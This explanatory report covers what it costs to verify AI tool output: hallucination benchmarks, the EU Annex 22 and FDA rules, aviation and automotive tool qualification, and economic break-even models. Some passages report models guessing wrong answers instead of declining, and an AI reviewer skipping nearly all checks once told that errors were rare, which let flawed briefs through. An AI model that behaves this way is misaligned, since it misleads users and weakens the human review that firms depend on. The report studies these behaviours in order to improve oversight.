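The 100% for the plain setup follows from the method, because the tool states no confidence and the reviewer, with nothing to sort by, must check everything. But the plain setup made no mistakes in field extraction, and with enough further tests a firm could justify checking only a sample of that work. So the figure applies to a firm that knows nothing about how its tool performs on each task.

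Asking for citations and confidence roughly halved the checking, which is the study's most useful result. The signal was surprisingly weak. The governed setup's average detectability was 0.63, below Ahuja's threshold, and the average across all setups for summaries of real filings was 0.52, close to chance. Some of the saving probably comes from tasks like field extraction, where there were no errors to catch, so a firm may not be able to skip half the checking on its hardest task.

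The further drop to 44% is doubtful. Ahuja calculated, with hindsight, that keeping errors within the limit would have required checking at least 47% in the verified setup. Checking 44% falls below that minimum, so part of the apparent reduction in checking probably came from letting errors through. The verified setup's breaches of the error limit are a weaker reason for doubt. Ahuja describes it as the only setup that broke the limit, but the governed setup did too, in three combinations compared with the verified setup's four.

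Having the model check its own work did not make it more accurate either. Compared with the plain setup, accuracy rose in 4 combinations and fell in 11, a difference that could be due to chance, and the response time more than doubled. The second pass did increase the share of cited passages that occurred in the source, from 93.3% in the governed setup to 95.2%. But a passage that occurs in the source may not support the claim attached to it.

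All three burden figures assume that the reviewer catches every error in the output they check. Otherwise the plain setup, with nearly 4% of its elements wrong, could not have met the 1% limit in every case.

Ahuja acknowledges other limits of the study. One person did the work, and the thresholds reflect one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs. Four of the six tasks used computer-generated documents, which are tidier than real ones, so accuracy on real documents is probably lower. Ahuja generated them with a script that set the values first and then wrote each document around them, to be sure of the right answers.

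Even so, one answer in the key was wrong. It treated a client as meeting the size thresholds for a professional investor, although the client's figures fell below all of them. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third seemed perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Four layers of automated checks missed the error, and Ahuja found it only because a result looked implausible. A firm that validates its own tool runs the same risk, and it will need a domain expert to write the key where the answers involve legal judgment.

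### How often models guess

A model can also save its user some checking by declining to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. The firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience. In the current version, each model gets each of 3,000 factual questions once, without access to search or other tools. At the test's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading with no penalty for wrong answers encourages models, and the companies training them, to attempt every question.

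Artificial Analysis defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers, as opposed to refusals to answer, among the questions the model did not get right. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

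The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all the answers it gave. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 of every 100 questions right. Of the other 42, it answered about 5 (11%) incorrectly and declined about 37, so about 7% of the answers it gave were wrong. A model that was right equally often but had a rate of 59% would give about 25 wrong answers per 100 questions, and 30% of its answers would be wrong. The questions are meant to be difficult, so error rates should be lower in ordinary use, especially when the model can search.

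A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows the answers, because a model that declines every question scores zero. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 1%, for the very small model MiniCPM5-1B, while much larger models led on accuracy. The rate still helps users plan how to check a model's work. When Gemini 4 Argon doesn't have the right answer, it nearly always declines, so the user can see which questions need attention. GPT-6.2 Astra gives a wrong answer in more than half of such cases.

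### New wording, new versions, new providers

Repeated runs normally use the same prompt, whereas two employees with the same question will word it differently. AA-Symmetry, a test in the Artificial Analysis Decision Index, measures whether such differences affect the answers of models that choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. It presents one question in several forms, moving or rewording the options or negating the question. A model scores zero on a question if its preferred option changes between forms, and otherwise loses marks according to how far the probability moves. With two options, for example, a model that gives its choice 90% in one form and 80% in another scores 0.8 out of 1. A model with perfect repeatability could still score zero if swapping the order of the options changed its choice.

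Updates can also change results, sometimes for the worse. When OpenAI moved from GPT-6.1 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, the model gained 2 points on Artificial Analysis's overall index but lost 14 on one of the firm's coding tests because it left out key facts more often. A company that used the old version for that kind of work and upgraded because of the overall score would have ended up with a worse tool for the job.

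The guessing rate has also moved in both directions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate was 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. The next month, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public and corrected faulty ones, so older rates are not directly comparable with newer ones. On the new set, the rate was 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

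Even the same version of a model can perform differently depending on who runs it. Many companies sell access to open-weight models on their own servers. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 such services, covering six models, with copies that the firm ran itself from the developers' official files. Of the 103 services, 79 matched the firm's copy to within the margin of error and 24 did worse. The worst results came from limits on the length of the output. One provider of the model GLM-5.3 cut it off after 16,384 tokens, often before it had finished reasoning, and it scored 7.6% on a set of science questions instead of 63.6%. Other providers garbled the instructions that the model sent to other software.

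Most of these causes are settings and bugs that change control is meant to catch, rather than randomness. A customer who reran a fixed set of test questions every month would probably notice the larger drops.

Repeated runs are a good way for such a customer to tell a real drop from ordinary variation. One part of the endpoint index consists of 25 questions about very long documents. When Artificial Analysis raised the number of runs per question from 10 to 25 and corrected the answer key for two questions, the average margin of error fell from 4.7 percentage points to 2.6. The firm calculates the margin from the differences between runs, which makes sense for comparing servers on identical questions. More runs would narrow the margin further, but they would not be better evidence of how the model handles documents outside the test.

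## What regulators and standards require of AI tools

Written rules require drug and aircraft makers to vet their tools, as a customer does informally by rerunning the same test questions every month. These rules show what institutions accept as adequate vetting, but the institutions disagree about generative AI. European drug regulators have proposed barring it from critical work, while the FDA would judge each use separately. Aviation and car standards let engineers use almost any tool if they check its output. Licensing rules for engineers hold one named person responsible for the result, whatever tool produced it.

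### Europe's draft rules for drug factories

In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international group of medicines regulators, opened a consultation on an addition to Europe's rules on good manufacturing practice. The addition, *Annex 22*, covers AI models in critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. One example is a model that accepts or rejects finished products.

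The draft allows such a model only if it is deterministic and static, meaning that it does not keep learning during use. The draft therefore states that companies should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications. Companies may use them in less critical work, but suitably qualified and trained people must always be responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit their purpose.

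The rules for the remaining models resemble those for validating a vial line. Before testing, an expert in the manufacturing process takes responsibility for describing the model's task and the full range of its inputs, including rare ones, and for setting the acceptance criteria. The criteria must require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A company that wants to automate the rejection of cracked vials therefore has to know how many its inspectors miss now.

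The test data must cover every relevant subgroup, such as each site or type of defect, with enough cases in each for statistical confidence. By the 3/n rule, supporting a 1% error limit takes 300 tests without an error, so supporting it separately for ten types of defect takes 3,000. The answer key must also be highly reliable, which may require several experts to label the cases independently. Independent labeling might have caught the mistake in Ahuja's key.

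Nobody may use the test data to develop the model, and the company must keep that data away from the model's developers. If the company is too small to do this, someone who may have seen the test data can work on the model only alongside a colleague who has not. During testing, the company logs the model's confidence in each result and considers having the model mark cases "undecided" when its confidence is very low.

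Once the model passes testing, the company must keep the model, the system around it and the whole process under change control, including any physical objects the model examines. The company must justify any decision not to retest after a change. It must also monitor whether inputs drift from those used in testing and whether conditions such as lighting change.

The draft also allows a company to test a model less when a human operator makes the final decision. The company must then include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's use, and monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. The operator may have to review or test every output, depending on the stakes and on how much the company has tested the model. The company can reduce this checking by testing the model more.

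### Where a language model falls short

Drapeau identifies four of the draft's controls that a company would struggle to apply to a language model on a vendor's servers: independent test data, explainability, confidence scores and change control. Some of these difficulties disappear if the company runs a fixed copy of an open-weight model itself.

| Requirement | Model on a vendor's servers | Fixed copy on the company's servers |
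|---|---|---|
| Same output for the same input | Not normally, since server load affects the calculation | Yes, with slower software |
| Test data kept out of training | Hard to show, except with cases newer than the model | Hard to show, except with cases newer than the model |
| Record of what drove each decision | Doubtful for free-text answers | Doubtful for free-text answers |
| Useful confidence score | Varies by task, so the company must measure it | Varies by task, so the company must measure it |
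| Change control | Only for changes that the company can detect | Yes |

Change control is the most serious obstacle for a hosted model, and Drapeau observes that the remedy has to start with the contract. The vendor would have to promise a fixed version, advance notice of changes, and enough detail for the customer to decide whether to retest.

Explainability is difficult wherever the model runs. The draft recommends techniques such as SHAP, which estimates how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, and LIME, which fits a simpler model around a single prediction. For a model that inspects vials, a heat map can show whether it reacted to a crack or to a reflection in the glass. A chatbot will explain its answer if asked, but the same model generates the explanation, which may not describe the calculation behind the answer. Drapeau warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation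 can be worse than none because it creates unwarranted confidence.

A language model's token probabilities don't show whether its answers are true, but a company can ask the model to state its confidence and measure whether it reports lower confidence when it is wrong. Ahuja's results suggest that many uses would fail this test and a few might pass.

A company can show that its test data are independent even when it cannot inspect what the vendor trained on, because the draft allows it to collect the data after training has finished. Drapeau's claim that independence is unprovable in such cases is therefore too strong. A drug maker could test a model on deviation reports that its staff wrote after the vendor completed that version. These reports may still resemble public documents in the training data, but so will the reports that the model processes in use. The main drawback is that the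 company would need new reports, with expert answers, for each version of the model.

The draft's ban on language models is also broader than the reasons given for it. With the software fix from Thinking Machines Lab, a company could run a frozen language model that always gives the same output for the same input. That model would meet both of the draft's conditions, but the draft would still exclude it because it is a language model. The fix would not make the model's answers more accurate, which suggests that identical output is a poor test of whether a model is fit for critical work.

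### The exclusion under review

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a November 2026 Pharmaceutical Online column by the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that one of the main themes was that the rules should not prohibit a technology outright. Many respondents preferred an approach based on how critical each use is.

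The European Medicines Agency (EMA) responded with a two-day workshop on possible safeguards. Experts presented their views in an open session on June 30, 2026, and the drafting group reviewed them in private on July 1. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page for the event lists the questions, many of which concern guardrails, the controls placed around a model to block or flag bad outputs. EMA asked how reliably guardrails catch fabricated data, how much human oversight companies would still need, and how a guardrail stays validated when the model behind it changes. It also asked whether some critical decisions can't be made safe by any combination of guardrails and oversight, and whether safeguards could take so much effort that companies should not use generative AI for those decisions.

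These questions show that the regulators are willing to reconsider, but not that they have settled on a replacement rule. The presentations may also have favored permission. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from three industry and professional associations for all six topics.

On November 4, 2026, Pharmaceutical Online described Annex 22 as still a consultation draft. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting gave early 2027 as the publication date. This fits Drapeau's report that the inspectors planned to send a final version to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026.

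### The FDA's alternative

In the United States, the FDA has not proposed banning any type of model. Its 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover drug discovery, or internal work (such as drafting a submission) that does not affect patients, drug quality or the reliability of studies.

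A company would have to establish a model's *credibility*, which the FDA defines as trust, based on evidence, in the model's performance for one context of use. The company would first define the question it wants to answer and the model's role in answering it, then assess the risk involved. It would then plan and run its tests, document the results and decide whether the model is adequate for that role.

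The risk depends on two things: how much the decision relies on the model, and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The FDA gives two hypothetical examples:

- **Monitoring patients in a trial.** A drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which participants may go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. Reliance and potential harm are both high, so the risk is high.
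- **Checking the fill level of vials.** A camera system inspects every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the potential harm is high. But the company also measures the volume in a sample from each batch before release, so it relies less on the model and the risk is medium.

If the evidence for a model falls short, the company can rely on the model less, for instance by adding another source of evidence. It can also test more rigorously, add controls, change the model or drop the planned use. When a person works with the model, the FDA wants the company to evaluate how the two perform together, not just the model alone.

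The FDA's approach is more flexible than the European draft and less definite. The FDA sets no pass mark and strongly encourages companies to discuss their plans with it early. This flexibility doesn't help a hosted language model much in high-risk work, because the FDA may want a description of the model's design, the data behind any pre-trained model and proof that the test data were independent, and a customer cannot supply much of this. For some low-risk uses, the FDA may request very little. In practice, the two regulators could reach similar decisions about the most critical tasks and differ mainly over those in the middle. The FDA issued the guidance as a draft on January 7, 2025, and Drapeau still referred to it as a draft in August 2026.

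On February 3, 2026, the FDA issued a separate final guidance for medical device makers, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*. It covers software that runs or supports production, and it expressly includes AI tools. Manufacturers must still validate the software and keep it validated, but the effort should be no greater than the risk requires. The framework does not require the software to give identical outputs.

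In two of the guidance's examples, software automatically orders materials and sends them to the production line. The examples differ only in whether a qualified person checks the materials before use. If someone does, a mix-up should not endanger patients, so the risk is not high. If the software does that check too, the risk is high and the manufacturer must provide more evidence. The FDA also lets a manufacturer reduce its testing when a later step examines all of a process's outputs, which resembles aviation's rule for tools whose output somebody verifies.

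The guidance also suggests that manufacturers use certifications and the vendor's own test records when they cannot audit a software vendor on site. For some low-risk functions, these may be all the assurance needed. This makes it easier to use a hosted AI tool for tasks such as sorting internal records, but the manufacturer remains responsible for keeping the tool in its validated state. *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* (Craven, 2025) reported that the earlier final version, from September 2025, did not address some industry concerns about validating certain kinds of software.

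### Aircraft and cars

DO-330 dates from 2011 and has no specific rules for language models, but its general rules settle most cases. A model that writes flight software falls under criterion 1, so a firm that wanted to skip checking the code would need evidence of how the tool's developer specified, designed and tested it. A language model gets its behavior from training, so unlike a conventional code generator, it has no written translation rules to review, and more testing would not supply them.

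A model used only to find errors in code would need just the lightest qualification level, TQL-5. The firm must still specify what the tool has to detect and test that the tool detects it. That is feasible for a rule such as "no function may call itself", but ordinary code checkers already enforce such rules exactly. Nobody can write down what a complete result would be for an instruction such as "find any unsafe logic". A hosted model adds a further problem, since the qualification would apply only to the version and environment the firm tested.

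The practical option is to leave the model unqualified and check its output. Engineers can have it draft code, then trace the code to its requirements, review it and test it as they would a colleague's work. This saves time on drafting but removes none of the required checks. A qualified checking tool can do some of these checks, an arrangement Pothon described for unqualified tools in general.

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, reaches a similar result by a different method. An engineering team first decides whether a fault in a tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one. If so, the team judges how likely its other checks are to prevent or catch the error:

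| Confidence that the team would prevent or catch the tool's error | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| High | TCL1 | None |
| Medium | TCL2 | Required |
| Low | TCL3 | Required, with the most stringent methods |

A team that uses a language model to write code for a brake controller can therefore avoid qualifying the model by arguing that reviews and tests will catch its mistakes. This approach is weak because the tool's level depends on the team's opinion of its own checks. A team that overrates its reviewers will assign the tool the lowest level, just as a team with excellent reviewers would.

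If the team cannot make that argument, ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify a tool: a record of successful use, an assessment of how the developer built it, tests against stated requirements, and development of the tool under a safety standard. For the most safety-critical functions, the standard favors the last two. A record of use applies only to the version that was used, so frequent updates make it nearly useless. Testing against requirements is the most realistic option for a language model, but only if the task is narrow enough to have clear requirements.

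Aviation bodies have written separate guidance for machine learning that operates in an aircraft or in air traffic control, as opposed to AI that helps engineers write software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and proposed more formal provisions in November 2025. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will work, and show that the training and test data represent those conditions and that the finished model performs well on new data. The guidance covers models that stop learning before approval. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, drafted a similar process standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

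Aviation regulators are prepared to accept software whose rules nobody wrote by hand, if the model is frozen and its task has clear limits, but this does not allow an engineer to trust a chatbot's code. Annex 22 allows trained models under similar conditions.

### The licensed engineer's signature

A third approach makes a person responsible. In the United States, a licensed professional engineer must sign and seal the plans for structures such as bridges and public buildings. Licensing boards require the engineer to be in "responsible charge", which means directing the work closely enough, and understanding it well enough, to answer for it. The boards do not approve the software used to produce the plans. The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbids members to sign plans on subjects in which they lack competence, or plans not prepared under their direction and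 control.

The society's Board of Ethical Review applied these principles to AI in its Case 24-02. An engineer had used AI to draft a technical report and a set of design plans. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but gave the plans only a high-level review, and the client later found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge by reviewing the plans so lightly, but it did not object to the use of AI as such.

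These rules never relied on the tool, so varying outputs pose no special difficulty for them. They also build in the assumption that only a domain expert can do the checking, which is the third premise of the argument against AI tools. But their reach is limited, because most US states exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products. Many of the people who design cars, machinery and software therefore never need a license.

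The equivalent at drug makers is the quality unit, the department with final responsibility for product quality. Drapeau thinks people can share the work with models, but a person must sign off on it. The FDA took the same position in its April 2026 warning letter to the manufacturer Purolea, which had used AI-generated documents without adequately reviewing them.

A signature shows who is responsible, but not whether anyone checked carefully. Drapeau points out that an operator in a sterile room can watch the process as it happens, but a reviewer of AI output sees only a finished text, which reads equally well whether it is right or wrong. Automation bias also makes careful review harder.

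Reviewers who approve every output one at a time can still miss a serious fault. In Pharmaceutical Online, Bhandari describes a European drug company that used an AI tool to classify deviations by risk. The quality team had to approve each classification, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then compared the results by site and found that the tool always rated one site's deviations as low or medium risk. The developers had trained the tool on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. The tool gave lower ratings to reports that lacked words such as "sterile", and some of the site's deviations should have been rated high risk.

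This is one consultant's account of one client, but it shows that checking every output can fail as a substitute for validation. People had reviewed all of the output, yet they noticed the error only when somebody combined several months of results. Annex 22's rule on subgroups would require tests on cases from the packaging site, which would probably have revealed the error before anyone used the tool there. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before using the tool at a site whose data it wasn't trained on.

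### Qualifying the reviewer along with the tool

If a system's safety depends on a reviewer, somebody should measure how well the reviewer works. Annex 22 partly addresses this by treating review as a manual process that the company must monitor. Bhandari thinks most teams will find this harder than testing software, because they have much less practice in showing that a person reviews consistently.

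Drapeau's proposal to qualify person, system, version and use together would turn this into a formal test. The reviewer would have to show, under realistic time pressure, that they can catch known types of failure in the particular task, including invented references, unsupported causal claims and altered facts. A certificate for completing an AI course would not count. The company would also have to show that the model can do the task, since a good reviewer can't make up for an unsuitable tool.

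The size of such a test follows from the 3/n rule. Suppose that a company plants 60 errors among a reviewer's normal work and the reviewer catches all of them. The company can then claim that the reviewer misses at most 5% of errors of that kind. If the model is wrong in 4% of cases, the share of wrong outputs that get through is

$$4\% \times 5\% = 0.2\%$$

A reviewer who misses half of the errors would let through 2%. Both signatures look the same on the document, but one system leaves ten times as many errors uncorrected as the other.

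The calculation holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the model's real ones. It also would not have exposed the fault in the deviation tool, where reviewers had little reason to suspect individual ratings. A company would also need to compare results across sites and over time.

The main practical objection is the amount of work. A company with ten reviewers, three tasks and four versions of the model a year would have to qualify 120 combinations annually. At 60 planted errors each, it would need 7,200 errors, many of them written by domain experts. The company could reduce this work by first retesting the model alone after an update, and retesting its reviewers only if the model had begun to make different kinds of mistakes. It could also insist on a version that stays fixed for a year, which would cut the combinations to 30.

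## When checking costs more than the tool saves: the economic models

Testing reviewers adds to the time that experts spend checking, which the fourth premise of the argument already treats as decisive. In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls this time the "verification tax". Frey counts the net gain from an AI tool as the time saved on the draft minus the time spent making sure that people can trust it, and argues that the checking sometimes cancels out the saving. In Frey's view, earlier software largely avoided the tax, because a spreadsheet does not make up arithmetic and a search engine does not make up sources. The Horizon case shows that this overstates the reliability of older software, but the subtraction is sound, and a firm can do it with four numbers.

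### The break-even formula

Suppose that a task takes $H$ minutes by hand. With the tool, a worker spends $g$ minutes prompting and waiting, then $v$ minutes checking the output. The worker accepts the output with probability $p$ and otherwise throws it away and does the task by hand. The expected time is

$$T = g + v + (1-p)H$$

This is less than $H$ only if

$$p > \frac{g+v}{H}$$

Suppose a task takes one hour by hand, and using an AI tool takes 5 minutes of prompting and 20 minutes of checking, with a 70% acceptance rate. The 30% chance of having to redo the task by hand adds an expected 18 minutes, so the expected time is 5 + 20 + 18 = 43 minutes, which saves 17 minutes. If checking takes 45 minutes instead, the expected time is 68 minutes, 8 minutes longer than working without the tool. The acceptance rate needed to break even rises from 42% to 83%.

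In the second case, even a tool that never failed would take 50 minutes and save only 10. Cutting a minute from the checking saves a minute, while raising the acceptance rate by ten percentage points saves six minutes. Ahuja makes the same distinction between kinds of work, arguing that a tool is worth using even if people check everything it produces, as long as checking takes much less effort than producing, as in field extraction. It is not worth using for work that depends on judgment, where checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding.

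The formula assumes that nobody checks work done by hand and that an hour costs the same whoever works it. Suppose a junior who costs $40 an hour does the one-hour task, and an expert who costs $120 an hour spends 20 minutes checking the tool's output. The tool cuts the expected time from 60 minutes to 43 but raises the cost from $40 to about $55, because 20 minutes of the expert's time costs as much as the junior's whole hour. But if the expert already spent 20 minutes checking the junior's work, the tool lowers the cost from $80 to about $67. The fourth premise is therefore much stronger for work that nobody used to check.

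### Wrong outputs that pass the check

The formula also leaves out false acceptance. If using the tool lets through extra errors at a rate $a$ per task, and each costs $c$ minutes to deal with later, the expected time becomes

$$T = g + v + (1-p)H + ac$$

In the first example the tool saves 17 minutes per task. If it also lets through two extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 17/0.02 = 850 minutes, or about 14 hours, to put right. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calls this figure the break-even defect cost and applies it to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen to be hard for it. Those who also got a short introduction to prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than consultants without AI, but were 24.5 percentage points more likely to be wrong. The tool saved time overall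 only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right, not much more than the 38 minutes the task took without AI.

So far $v$ has been fixed, but workers choose how long to check. Lijo models the choice as a search. If an error is present, finding it takes $\kappa$ minutes on average, and the chance of not having found it shrinks exponentially as the search goes on. Repairing a found error takes $R$ minutes. For a tool with error rate $q$, more checking pays until the chance that an undetected error remains has fallen to

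$$q^* = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

and reaching that point takes $\kappa \ln(q/q^*)$ minutes. Below an error rate of $q^*$, checking isn't worth the time.

Lijo's example assumes a search time of 5 minutes, a repair time of 10 minutes and a loss of 600 minutes for each missed error, which puts $q^*$ at about 0.85%. A worker should then spend about 12 minutes checking a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, but less than one minute checking one that is wrong 1% of the time. In both cases, about 0.85% of outputs are still wrong after checking. A better tool therefore saves time, but the finished work doesn't get more accurate until the tool is good enough to leave unchecked.

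This supports the reply that checking time will fall as AI improves, provided that workers know how good their tool is. If the tool's true error rate is above about 8.5%, a worker who thinks it is ten times more reliable than it is will save about 12 minutes per task by the clock but lose more than 33 minutes once the extra errors are counted. By the 3/n rule, establishing that a tool is good enough to leave unchecked also takes about 350 audited drafts without an error. The exact figures depend on the exponential search, but Lijo proves that too much trust never makes work slower or better, whatever the pattern of detection.

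Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer checking short financial briefs, some with a wrong figure planted in them. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. When 30% of the drafts were wrong and the reviewer was told so, it missed no errors. When it was told that 3% were wrong, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By that count, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and lost 135 minutes to errors. The reviewer also departed from the economic model by checking either everything or nothing in almost every case. People may behave differently, but firms already use AI reviewers in this way.

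### GDPval's expert tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies a calculation like the break-even formula to real professional work. The OpenAI benchmark consists of tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, a professional needed an average of 404 minutes to complete each task, worth $361 at median wages. Reviewing an output took 109 minutes, worth $86.

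Patwardhan and colleagues counted an output as acceptable only if an expert in blind grading preferred it to a professional's version. They then compared three ways of working. In the first, people use the output without review. In the second, a professional reviews one output and does the task by hand if it isn't good enough. In the third, which they call "try n times, then fix it", the professional asks for a new output after each rejection and takes over after n failures. With no limit on the number of tries, the expected time is $(g+v)/p$. Speeds below are relative to working by hand, so a value under 1 means that using the tool is slower.

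| Model | Acceptance rate | No review | One try | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

A model breaks even when about 28% of its outputs are accepted, a rate that GPT-4o missed and o4-mini barely reached. Allowing more tries made GPT-4o less worthwhile, because each try took nearly two hours to review and only one in eight succeeded. GPT-5 saved somewhat more money than time, cutting costs by a factor of 1.18 with one try and 1.63 with unlimited tries.

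These figures are probably too pessimistic about GPT-5, because an output can lose to a professional's version and still be usable. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing outputs, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the same share of all outputs that failed to win are that poor, and a professional redoes only those, trying GPT-5 once is about 2.2 times as fast as working by hand. Lijo estimates that the speedup ranges from 1.12 to 3.56 times, depending on how much work a rejected draft needs. Even a perfect model could not exceed the upper limit, because reviewing its output would still take 109 minutes.

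Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the time spent reviewing professionals' own work, though they say such review is common for these tasks. If it takes the same 109 minutes, the baseline rises to 513 minutes, and GPT-5's speedup rises from 1.12 to 1.20 with one try and from 1.39 to 1.76 with unlimited tries. Counting the checks that human work already received therefore improves the result for GPT-5, but doesn't transform it.

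Other omissions make the tool look better. The calculation counts the model's running time but not the time spent writing prompts, and GPT-5 did worse when prompts gave less context. It also assumes that every task has the same chance of success on each new try, but a real model may fail at some tasks every time.

The most important omission is the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. About 3% of GPT-5's failures were rated catastrophic, or nearly 2% of all its outputs. If reviewers catch nine in ten of these, about one output in 550 would still do serious harm. Trying GPT-5 once saves 44 minutes per task, or roughly 400 hours over 550 tasks. If we ignore the serious mistakes professionals make themselves, the tool is worth using only if each such mistake costs less than the value of 400 hours of work. A mistake in a sales brochure could plausibly cost less than that,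 but a wrong diagnosis is much less likely to.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* compares models newer than GPT-5 on the same 220 tasks. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with a rating of 1890, ahead of GPT-5.5. The ratings don't measure how often a professional would accept the work, so they can't go into the formula. But if a newer model reached an acceptance rate of 80% with GPT-5's running time, one try would be 2.1 times as fast as working by hand. A much larger speedup would require faster review.

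### Scarce experts and slow feedback

The GDPval calculation assumes that a firm can buy an hour of review at the going wage. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which those hours run short. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks.) The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of checking it depends on people:

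$$c_H = w(S)\,\frac{t}{S}$$

Here $t$ is the time until it becomes clear whether the result was right, $S$ is the checker's experience, and $w(S)$ is the wage for that experience. A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to show. Catalini and colleagues count the wait as a cost because someone is liable for the mistake until it is found. Experience lowers the cost by helping an expert foresee the result, but the expert's higher wage can cancel out the saving. An expert who works twice as fast for three times the pay makes each check 50% more expensive.

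The two costs divide work into four zones:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The danger is the Runaway Risk Zone, where a firm gains by using unchecked AI output while others bear much of the loss when it is wrong. Catalini and colleagues expect pay to fall for work that computers can measure and to rise for experts who check high-stakes results and accept liability for them.

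Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of such experts to shrink. People learn to check work by first doing it, and firms are giving AI the routine tasks that once trained juniors. They call this the "missing junior loop", and Frey has the same worry about law firms and analysts. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaced work rather than assisting it. This is evidence of fewer juniors now, but a shortage of experts would take years to appear. Catalini also thinks AI could speed up training. According to MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), practicing with AI might compress years of experience into months, but this has not been measured.

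The model usefully explains why checking could become expensive, but it contains no measured costs, and part of its conclusion follows from a definition. Once a machine can do a check, such as running a software test, Catalini and colleagues count it as ordinary production instead of human checking. The remaining human checking is therefore hard to automate by definition, and how much will remain is an open question. Slow feedback also predates AI. Investment firms have always waited years to learn whether a junior analyst's advice was good, but AI increases the number of recommendations that can accumulate in the meantime.

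### Paying people to stay alert

Even a firm with enough experts has to get them to check its AI tool's outputs carefully. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes a "human-AI contracting paradox" described by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. Reviewers of a reliable tool spend effort on outputs that are almost always right, so keeping them vigilant costs more as the tool improves.

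In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that when a firm pays reviewers based only on accuracy, it must pay more for careful checking as the AI makes fewer errors, whatever payment rule it uses. For example, suppose a firm can't see how hard a reviewer works, so it pays a bonus for each correct result. Careful checking catches every error but takes effort that the reviewer values at $2 per output. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $20. The minimum rises to $200 at an error rate of 1% and $2,000 at 0.1%. More elaborate payment rules may slow this growth.

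If each missed error costs the firm $10,000 and the error rate is 1%, $2 of effort prevents an average loss of $100. But the firm would have to offer $200 to get that effort, so it does better without the check. Bastani and Cachon expect firms in this position to delay adopting the tool, rely on it unchecked, or prefer a less reliable tool that keeps people engaged. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* had earlier modeled a similar tension between better AI and human effort, and tested it in a field experiment with 181 recruiters.

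As a remedy, Yin and colleagues also propose planting errors and paying reviewers to find them. If a firm plants errors in 5% of outputs and pays $40 for each one caught, careful checking earns the reviewer $2 per output on average, however reliable the tool is. The firm pays about $2 instead of $200, plus the cost of making the planted errors. The remedy works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones.

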